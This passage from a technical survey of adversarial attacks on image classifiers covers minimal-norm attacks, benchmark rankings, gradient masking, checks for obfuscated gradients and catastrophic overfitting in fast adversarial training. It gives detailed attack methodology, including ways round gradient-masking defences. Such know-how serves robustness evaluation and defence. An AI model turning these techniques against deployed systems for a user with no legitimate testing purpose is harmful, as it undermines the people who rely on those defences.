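The search over c is the main expense. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best constant on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a current length ε, initially 1, and repeats these operations:

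1. Compute the loss gradient g at the current image and add αg/‖g‖₂ to δ.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the network, or by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their legal range.

DDN returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found. It uses the linear approximation to choose the direction, since each move is the ℓ2 gradient step at the current point. It adjusts the length, ε, based only on whether the last image fooled the network, so it does not need to estimate the distance to the boundary. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies ε by 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, that shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, which makes the search finer as it settles.

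Rony and colleagues report that their attack, DDN, achieves results comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with as few as 100 iterations. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN found smaller perturbations in less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is closer to DeepFool. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced it for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and max norms. Like DeepFool, it linearises the logit gaps and projects onto the nearest linearised boundary, but it keeps the projection within the pixel range and combines the projections of the current image and the original. After crossing the boundary, FAB moves part of the way back towards x and continues. These changes address DeepFool's two weaknesses, which are measuring distance from the current image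 instead of the original and stopping too early.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) extends the adjustable length to four norms, including the count of changed pixels. Its attack, FMN, alternates between two updates. *HO-FMN* (2024), a method for tuning FMN's settings, calls them the δ-step and the ε-step. The δ-step moves the perturbation δ along the gradient towards a wrong label while keeping its size within the current limit ε. The ε-step lowers this limit when the network misclassifies the image and raises it otherwise. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it uses a linear approximation to estimate the distance to the decision boundary as the current size of δ plus the remaining logit gap divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. Pintor reports smaller perturbations and faster convergence than earlier attacks under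 every norm except ℓ2, where FMN performs about as well as the best of them.

### Rankings at equal cost

Papers that introduce an attack usually choose their own networks, settings and number of steps. AttackBench gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows about 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues record the best perturbation each attack finds within that limit and compare its accuracy curve with that of an ideal attack, formed by taking the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Their score, called optimality, is

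(ρ(0)ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

where ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero and both areas stop at ε₀. Suppose that a network classifies three images correctly, the ideal distances are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1, 2.5 and 4. The ideal area is 2. The attack's area is the mean of 1, 2.5 and 3, or 2.17, because the curve stops at ε₀ = 3. Optimality is (3 − 2.17)/(3 − 2), or 83%.

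Cinà and colleagues search over ε to score fixed-budget attacks in the same way. They double ε after a failure or halve it after a success until they have lower and upper bounds, then bisect, using ten runs in total. The table gives average scores under the max norm on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of which are defended. PDPGD is a minimal-norm attack from 2021.

| Attack | Type | Optimality (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
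|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | 97.5 | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method | Fixed budget | 94.6 | 999 | 989 |
| PDPGD | Minimal norm | 90.8 | 992 | 992 |
| FGSM | Fixed budget, one step | 62.9 | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner, weakest version | Minimal norm | 62.5 | 1,321 | 640 |
| DeepFool, weakest version | Minimal norm | 46.8 | 129 | 128 |

Under the max norm, a fixed-budget attack with a search over ε finds smaller perturbations than attacks designed to minimise perturbation size. Under ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD both score 92.9%, and FMN scores 90.8%. The ℓ2 gradient step scores 37.9%, and DeepFool scores 40.6% or 32.3%, depending on the library.

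FGSM's lead over DeepFool may not contradict the 2015 results, because the comparison has changed. FGSM now uses a separate ε for each image, most of the networks are defended, and the DeepFool score comes from the weakest of several implementations. Carlini and Wagner's attack must also complete its search over c in a small fraction of the steps it originally used. Some versions of that attack and of FAB waste passes by backpropagating from two logits separately, when one backward pass from their difference gives the same gradient.

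Implementation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On ImageNet under the max norm, Auto-PGD scores 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the library's default loss is the difference of logits ratio, while the original code uses cross-entropy. Nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient or use only its signs, so the gradient's length doesn't set the step size. None of the top-ranked attacks keeps the step size fixed.

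### Combining minimal-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench finds the smallest known perturbation for every image. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine several attacks, dividing a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among them. They use 17 networks to decide the division and 13 others to test the result. For the max norm, 7,500 of the 12,000 passes go to a new minimal-norm version of Auto-PGD. This version sets its initial radius from the linearised distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient, and then adapts the radius much as FMN does.

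The table gives the number of test networks on which the 12,000-pass combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve | AutoAttack's standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| max | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the standard max-norm budget, AutoAttack still lowers accuracy by 0.2 points more than the combination does, on average. The combination's clearest advantage is under ℓ2, where it lowers accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average.

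The attacks in these comparisons used different numbers of passes. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so under the max norm it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on average, depending on the network. For one budget, it therefore uses fewer passes than the 12,000-pass combination. For a whole curve, it usually uses more on robust networks, because Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets. They joined the ten points with straight lines, which overestimates the area wherever the true curve lies below the lines, so the whole-curve comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack.

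They also suggest a way to save passes when comparing a new defence with an old one. More passes can only lower a measured curve, so if the new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old network's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence. This assumes that no stronger attack would lower the old network's curve much further.

All the attacks in the combination follow gradients, so if a defence makes the gradient misleading or unavailable, they may all return too large a distance. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully.

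## Recognising a model that resists only the single step

A network can have a misleading gradient even if nobody designed it to. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches of ImageNet photographs, half of them perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class. The table gives the percentage of test images that this network classified correctly, with an ordinary Inception v3 in the last column for comparison.

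| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Ordinary network, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 29.5 |
| Iterated, least likely class | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Iterated, true class | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 25.9 |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is 73.9% after the one-step attack and 1.5% after the iterated version. The ordinary network's accuracy under the iterated attack is 0.7%, so adversarial training improved it by less than one percentage point. When the attack moves away from the true class instead, the adversarially trained network does slightly worse than the ordinary one.

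Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure themselves, but argued that iterated perturbations transfer poorly between networks, which would give the trained network some indirect protection against an attacker who can't see its weights. Tramèr and colleagues tested that argument on the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and explained why the training had failed.

### Two ways to make the training loss small

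Training on FGSM examples minimises the average of

L(θ, x + δ_θ, y), where δ_θ = ε sign(g)

The perturbation has the subscript θ because the weights determine it too. They affect how the network classifies the perturbed image, and they also affect which perturbation the attack computes. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring this average close to zero in two ways:

- At a robust minimum, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, so L(x + δ_θ) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0.
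- At a degenerate minimum, L(x + δ_θ) is far below max L(x + δ). The linear approximation fits the loss badly, so FGSM returns a nearly harmless perturbation although damaging ones exist within the budget.

The training loss is equally low at both minima, so the developer can't use it to determine which one the network has reached. A network at the degenerate minimum exhibits gradient masking, in which the local gradient misleads attacks even though damaging perturbations exist within the budget.

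If the network had simply overfitted, learning to recognise only single-step perturbations, the perturbations computed from it would still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that they were weaker than those computed from an ordinary network. An ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 misclassified 19.6% of unperturbed images, 38.0% of images perturbed with the ordinary Inception v3's gradient, and 30.8% of those perturbed with the trained network's gradient. Adversarial training doesn't generally weaken perturbations in this way, since Carlini and colleagues recommend PGD-trained networks as strong sources for transfer.

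### Measurements on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues compared the single step towards the least likely class with an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images:

| Average over the images | Ordinary network | Trained on the single step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after the iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the two perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Norm of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

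They write that the single step "gets within 19% of the optimum loss" on the ordinary network, meaning that it reaches about a fifth of the iterative attack's loss. They call the figure an approximation ratio, and their appendix describes it as a comparison of the two attacks' losses. Read literally, the phrase would mean that the single step reaches at least 81% of the optimum, and the 7% for the trained network would then mean that training made the linear approximation more accurate, the opposite of their conclusion. Since the iterative attack may itself miss the maximum, the single step's true share of the optimum could be even lower than 19%.

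A fifth of a very high loss is often enough to change the label. The ordinary network misclassifies 69.6% of images after the single step, even though that step has little in common with the iterative perturbation. If both perturbations changed every pixel by the full ε, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that their signs agreed for 56.5% of the pixel values, and a cosine of 0.02 would mean 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

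The trained network resists the single step because its loss bends sharply close to each image. The loss isn't flat there, since the gradient norm is larger than on the ordinary network. A linear approximation from this gradient predicts a large rise in loss that the step doesn't produce.

Masking affects some images more than others. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images that the trained network classified correctly and looked for damaging perturbations aligned with the gradient. At budgets of 10 and 16 brightness levels, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, they found at least 90 such perturbations, all at right angles to one another.

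They saw the same pattern on MNIST, where they computed the training perturbations from the predicted label to avoid label leaking. On one convolutional network, the single step's share of the iterative loss fell from 17% to 0%, to the nearest per cent. A degenerate minimum can therefore arise without label leaking.

### Transferred perturbations and a random first step

The next table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16, again for steps towards the least likely class. The transferred step is the most damaging of those that Tramèr and colleagues computed on the other four networks.

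| Network attacked | Own single step | Transferred single step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 39.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, trained on the single step | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on the single step | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

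On the three ordinary networks, the white-box step causes more errors than a perturbation computed on another network, as expected. Contrary to the hope of indirect protection, both adversarially trained networks make more errors under a perturbation from another network than under their own. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of unperturbed images. A perturbation from its own gradient adds only 4.6 percentage points of error, while one from Inception v4 adds 14.3.

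The fourth column shows the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to escape the sharp bend near the image. They call it R+FGSM, or R+Step-LL in the least-likely-class version used here. For each pixel, the attacker tosses a coin and moves it up or down by α, then computes the gradient at the new point x′ and spends the rest of the budget:

δ = α sign(noise) + (ε − α) sign(∇L(x′, y))

If the loss is linear, the random step uses up part of the perturbation budget without changing the loss on average. The remaining step raises the loss by (ε − α)‖g‖₁. With α = ε/2, as in the table, that is half of FGSM's increase, because about half the pixels move by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss and the others return to where they started.

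On a masked network, taking a random step first can be worth this drawback. Suppose many pixels affect the loss independently, each with a slope of −0.1 per level within two levels of its original value and +0.1 beyond that. With a budget of 16 levels, FGSM follows the slope at the original value and darkens every pixel by 16, which changes the loss by 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2 per pixel. A random step of 8 levels up or down moves every pixel to where the slope is +0.1, so the gradient step then brightens them all by the remaining 8. Pixels that first went up end at +16 and each raise the loss by 1.2, while those that first went down return to their original values and leave it unchanged. The average increase is 0.6 per pixel, half of the best possible result.

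The random step raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, still using one gradient. Two gradient steps caused fewer errors, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion doesn't extend to the trained Inception-ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused more errors than the random step.

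### Compare FGSM with a long PGD attack

An evaluator with a finished network should first run many-step PGD on the images already tested with FGSM, at the same ε. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) reports accuracies that show how much this check can reveal, using 20 steps of PGD and a max-norm budget of 8 levels.

| Data | Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
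|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.30 | 53.96 | 47.92 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | FGSM | 77.10 | 40.51 | 2.84 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | PGD | 68.18 | 40.50 | 33.72 |

The first network is suspicious because its accuracy under attack is higher than its clean accuracy, and a useful attack would not raise accuracy. The two ImageNet networks are harder to tell apart by FGSM accuracy, which differs by only 0.01 points, but PGD reduces one to 33.72% and the other to almost zero.

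If PGD brings accuracy close to zero, the network isn't robust at that budget and the evaluator can stop. If accuracy stays high, the attack may not have converged. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. They write that white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but also cite a case that needed a million.

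A single-step attack can also beat an iterative one, even though the iterative attack should be stronger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this as one of five symptoms of masked gradients. It probably happens because the iterative attack gets stuck at a poor local maximum. Kurakin and colleagues' network has the opposite symptom, since its gradient misleads the single-step attack but not the iterated attack towards the least likely class.

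A small gap between FGSM and PGD doesn't prove that either attack works, since saturation can stop both. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and overcame this by modifying the loss.

PGD can also fail under one norm and work under another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained an MNIST network on max-norm PGD examples and attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD but 0.0% when they averaged the gradient over random points near the current image at each step. They conclude that training on multi-step attacks also reaches a degenerate minimum. But under the max norm used in training, their attack lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3%, and they did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. Their result is stronger evidence that ℓ2 PGD is unreliable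 on that kind of network than that PGD training fails in general.

DeepFool is a poor substitute for the long attack. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Vivek and Babu measured an average DeepFool distance of 0.39 for an ordinary network and 0.70 for the FGSM-trained one, which suggests that FGSM training made the network much more robust. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the distances were 0.32 and 0.23, so the FGSM-trained network was more fragile than the ordinary one.

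### Sweep the budget

The next check repeats both attacks over a range of ε. A robust network should lose accuracy as ε grows, but the single-step accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' network stays between 73.5% and 74.5% while ε grows eightfold. Vivek and Babu plotted average loss against ε under FGSM and found that it rose steadily on a PGD-trained network but not on an FGSM-trained one.

The range of ε should include values that the developer did not train on. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε for each training image.

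Under FGSM, accuracy on the ordinary Inception v3 also rises between ε = 8 and ε = 16, so a curve that rises and falls doesn't prove that adversarial training has caused masking. Such a curve is more worrying under PGD, because it suggests the search is failing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Auto-PGD's results on one network did not change steadily with ε. Athalye and colleagues also treat a success rate below 100% with an unlimited perturbation budget as a sign that the attack needs improvement.

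A network's failure at large ε is limited evidence that it is robust at small ε, because even a badly aimed perturbation can succeed if it is large enough. An attack hampered by masking may therefore fail at 4 levels and succeed at 16. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images before classifying them, nonetheless argues that a network which consistently fails at larger ε is more likely to be truly robust at smaller ε.

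### Start from random points

R+FGSM is the version of this check that takes the least computation, since it needs only one gradient per image. How much the random step changes the error matters more than whether the error rises or falls. The step raised error by 6 to 10 points on the three ordinary ImageNet networks, but by 16 and 38 points on the adversarially trained ones. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, a random step made FGSM weaker.

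For PGD, Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have been effective.

A network can pass the R+FGSM check and still be vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples, but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD.

### Try transferred perturbations

Carlini and colleagues recommend a source network as similar to the defended network as possible, such as the same architecture without the defence. They also suggest a PGD-trained network. If perturbations computed on the source network cause more errors in the defended network than those computed with full access to it, the white-box attack is failing to find effective perturbations that exist.

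The comparison depends on which white-box attack the evaluator runs. Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 98.54% accuracy under its own FGSM perturbations but only 78.7% under those from another architecture, and this gap exposes the masking. If the evaluator runs white-box PGD instead, accuracy is 0.01% and the same transfer result looks normal. The transfer result also overstates the network's robustness by more than 78 points, so a transferred attack can reveal masking without showing how vulnerable the network is.

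*Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that white-box attacks severely damaged the object detector it studies, while transferred perturbations did almost nothing. The paper takes this expected order as evidence that the detector's gradients must carry useful information. That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the white-box attack found the worst perturbations, and the paper leaves a full AutoAttack evaluation to future work.

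### Try attacks that don't use the gradient

Some gradient-free attacks estimate slopes from the network's output probabilities. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, need only the predicted label, which makes them slower but harder for a defence to disrupt by accident. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results image by image. A gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on an image where a gradient-based one fails, and any such images are the place to look for the fault.

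Random search is easier to run. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget and treat any error found only this way as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Finding no errors is very weak evidence of robustness, because random noise is much weaker than a chosen perturbation. Most gradient-free attacks also do badly on randomised networks, so their failure there isn't evidence of robustness.

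A related test needs no new attack. *Keep It Real* replaced the gradient of one defence with random noise and got a comparable result, which suggests that the real gradient had given the attack no useful direction.

### Plot the loss along and across the gradient

For a handful of images, the evaluator can compute the loss on a grid of points

x + ε₁u + ε₂v

where u = sign(g) and v is a second pattern of signs. On a grid of 41 × 41 points, this takes 1,681 forward passes per image. A sharp bend near x, with higher loss elsewhere in the square, means that the gradient at x gives a poor picture of the loss within the budget.

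How much the plot can show depends on the choice of v. Vivek and Babu used random signs, which are enough to reveal a bend but unlikely to point towards an error. Tramèr and colleagues used the signed gradient of another Inception network, whose perturbations they knew to be damaging. Their plot therefore shows the high loss that FGSM misses as well as the bend, though they needed a second plot, zoomed in around x, to make the bend visible.

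A smooth plot doesn't rule out masking, because it covers only two directions in an input space that has 268,203 dimensions for Inception v3. Masking also varies between images, so a few plots may all come from unaffected ones.

### Repairing the attack

When the checks point to masking learned from single-step training, PGD with random starts is usually repair enough. Other defences mask the gradient by construction, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Their adapted attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The repair depends on the cause:

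- If an operation has no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- If the network is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws at each step.
- If a long internal loop makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker optimises a different variable that avoids differentiating through the loop.

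One of the defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units when classifying an image. Its designers tested it only against a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero at a budget of 8 levels, using an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported that, combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under their own iterative attack but only 67% under transferred perturbations, which is a symptom of masking. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding to lower accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

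No fixed checklist replaces attacks designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues say their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that an ineffective defence could pass every item. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences by looking for weaknesses in each paper and its code, designing a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revising the attack after each attempt. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, gradient masking still leads researchers to overestimate robustness, and no single test procedure yet covers deterministic networks, randomised networks, multimodal systems and AI agents.

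## Training on single-step perturbations

Training on single-step perturbations is fast because the attack adds only one gradient computation per batch, but the resulting network may resist only single-step perturbations. Modified versions of this training published since 2020 have produced networks that also withstand PGD attacks with many steps, but a network can still lose most of its robustness within a hundred batches while the training loss looks normal.

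### What one gradient saves

Adversarial training approximately solves the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues by alternating between an attack on one batch of images and one update of the weights θ. FGSM training computes two gradients per batch, one for the attack and one for the update, while PGD-10 training computes eleven, so FGSM training can be at most about 5.5 times as fast.

For part of training, a single FGSM step can raise the loss nearly as much as PGD does. In a CIFAR-10 run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM until training failed.

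In early experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST digits and FGSM-perturbed copies of them, which lowered its error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Huang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on ℓ2 gradient steps, and these also resisted that attack far better than ordinary networks. But both groups tested only with single-step attacks. Kurakin, Tramèr, Mądry and their colleagues later broke such networks with iterative attacks, after which most researchers dismissed FGSM training as ineffective.

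### A random start and a longer step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the method by changing where the step begins. For each pixel they draw a random η between −ε and ε, compute the gradient at x + η, and set

δ = η + α sign(∇L(x + η)), clipped to between −ε and ε

They recommend a step size α of 1.25ε. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 brightness levels, against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. All five networks used the same architecture and the same techniques for fast training.

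| Training attack | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from x, step of 8 levels | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' table, PGD training has 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than this training, though they write that this training is as effective. Their claim holds only if this training is compared with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network and a weaker attack.

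The single step also accounts for only a small part of the speedup. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD training code took about 83 hours on their hardware. With the same fast schedule and half-precision arithmetic, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, less than three times as long as single-step training.

Their best evidence that the robustness is real comes from two small MNIST networks, one trained with FGSM and the other with PGD. An exact verification program proved that the FGSM-trained network classifies 96.8% of the digits correctly under every perturbation within ε = 0.1, and the PGD-trained network 96.7%. The proof doesn't depend on gradients, so gradient masking can't explain this result. The program was too slow for ε = 0.3 or for larger datasets.

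Two of the FGSM runs in the table ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues found that the robustness disappears suddenly during training and named this catastrophic overfitting. As a partial remedy, they attacked a small batch of training images with PGD and stopped training when accuracy on them dropped. With early stopping, the first run in the table had 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% accuracy without an attack.

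### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a preprint, recorded the event at a finer timescale. He trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8 levels, and saved the weights every 100 batches. That is about a quarter of an epoch, or pass through the training data. He also saved a running average of the weights, w̄, which the training code updates after every batch:

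w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

Robustness collapsed between two successive checkpoints.

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A developer who tracks clean accuracy would think training had improved. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, partly because 100 batches after the collapse, the new weights make up only about 5% of the average.

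Measurements taken once per epoch gave no consistent warning that PGD-10 accuracy was about to drop. Pan measured more often and found that the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before the drop.

A short PGD attack is also an unreliable monitor. The collapsed network had 86% robust accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2 levels each, but a ten-step attack broke it.

About 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to be images whose true class led by a small margin. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation of 0.48).

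### Lost linearity and the length of the step

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which they measure by gradient alignment:

A = average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Here η is again a random change of up to ε per pixel. The measure is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction everywhere within the budget, and near 0 if the gradient at a nearby point is unrelated to the one at x. In their plain FGSM run, the measure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

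Wong and colleagues had explained the benefit of a random start differently, suggesting that training needs varied perturbations, including some that move a pixel by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations after setting every pixel's change to either −ε or ε. The network's robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety was not necessary.

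They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance. Writing a for α/ε, the root mean square change per pixel is

ε √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

For the recommended a = 1.25, the formula gives 0.89ε, or about 7 levels at ε = 8. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a 7-level step and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the run with a random start. For a = 2, the formula gives the full ε, which fits the collapse of the run with a 16-level step.

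A shorter step only makes the problem appear at a larger ε. In one set of experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6 levels, and the random start extended the range to 9. At 10 levels, robust accuracy was zero.

They also found the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. A filter passes over small patches of the image, and its ReLU unit is active on some of them. If all patches have equal weight, the gradient alignment of a network with one filter is

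A = (patches active at both x and x + η) / √(patches active at x × patches active at x + η)

Suppose the edge-detecting filter is active on 4 of 100 patches, and noise raises the number to 50, including the original 4. The alignment is then 4/√200 ≈ 0.28. Setting this filter to zero raised the four-filter network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a responsible filter in deep networks.

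Alignment is high before training starts. It is provably at least 0.5 in very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights, and it measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. This agrees with the theorems that a single step succeeds on random networks. FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations because the loss becomes less linear during training, but this does not explain why training produces weights for which that happens.

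### Does the network overfit to one step size?

In *SORA* (ICML 2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues attribute the collapse to training with perturbations of a fixed size. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8 levels, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6 levels but dropped sharply at 2. It also dropped when they moved the image 6 levels against the gradient, which should have made it easier to classify. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had varied ε during training for a similar reason in 2016.

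The pattern is a useful sign of collapse, but a fixed perturbation size alone can't cause it. PGD training with every pixel changed by exactly ε stayed robust, and so did FGSM training with a fixed step of 7 levels. Teymourian and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that varying the size matters less than choosing a suitable one. Their method adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss, then draws a random step for each pixel. On a medical dataset, removing the random draw lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive size lowered it to 17.23%.

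*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early symptom, abnormal adversarial examples, which are training images whose loss falls under a single-step attack meant to raise it. A few appear before the collapse. Since g·δ is always positive for FGSM, the loss falls only when curvature outweighs the linear term, so these examples support the explanation based on lost linearity.

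### Do the weights drift, or does training pull them?

Pan asks why training doesn't correct the collapse. He took pairs of averaged weights w̄ and current weights w, moved along the straight line between them, and recomputed the FGSM perturbations at each point. For the pairs after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% along the line, while the training loss varied by at most 7.5% in either direction. He concludes that the random noise of training moves the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient is too small to bring them back.

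The loss may be less flat than it appears from the 7.5% change. Pan's protocol smooths the labels with a factor of 0.4, so under the usual definition of label smoothing even a perfect prediction has a loss of about 1.44, while a uniform guess over ten classes has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change around a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between them.

The earlier run also suggests a pull rather than a drift, because accuracy under FGSM doubled at the moment of collapse, so the training loss probably fell considerably. Pan also reports that FGSM accuracy rises after the collapse, but he finds no improvement in the training loss at the end of his line. Measuring the training loss without label smoothing on the same checkpoints would help settle the question.

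His argument that averaging removes the drift relies on the displacement being stationary, in which case its expected square would not grow. But he also says that the expected square grows in proportion to the number of batches T, as in a random walk. For a random walk, the expected square of the running average grows too, at about a third of the rate, so averaging would delay the collapse rather than prevent it. The training records he examined fit this reading. The averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, 6–24 epochs late, and in all 9 CIFAR-100 runs for which he could recover the timing.

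### Does the perturbation act as a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from doctored training images, that makes a network give a certain label to any image with a certain pattern added. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations come to work similarly. In their account, each perturbation carries a weak pattern for the true class, and the network learns to classify the image by that pattern instead of by what the image shows. This is close to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

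To test the idea, they penalised perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class. At ε = 16 levels, the penalty raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of Wong and colleagues' random-start method from 0.00% to 14.76%. The penalty as printed depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an implementation needs a smooth substitute for it.

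Their other measurements fit the idea less well. Perturbations for different classes overlapped completely on the collapsed network, although a class-specific trigger should keep them apart. On the healthy network they were clearly separate. Zhao and colleagues say the trigger is only a marginal part of the perturbation. A more direct test would add one class's average perturbation to images of other classes and check whether the network labels them differently.

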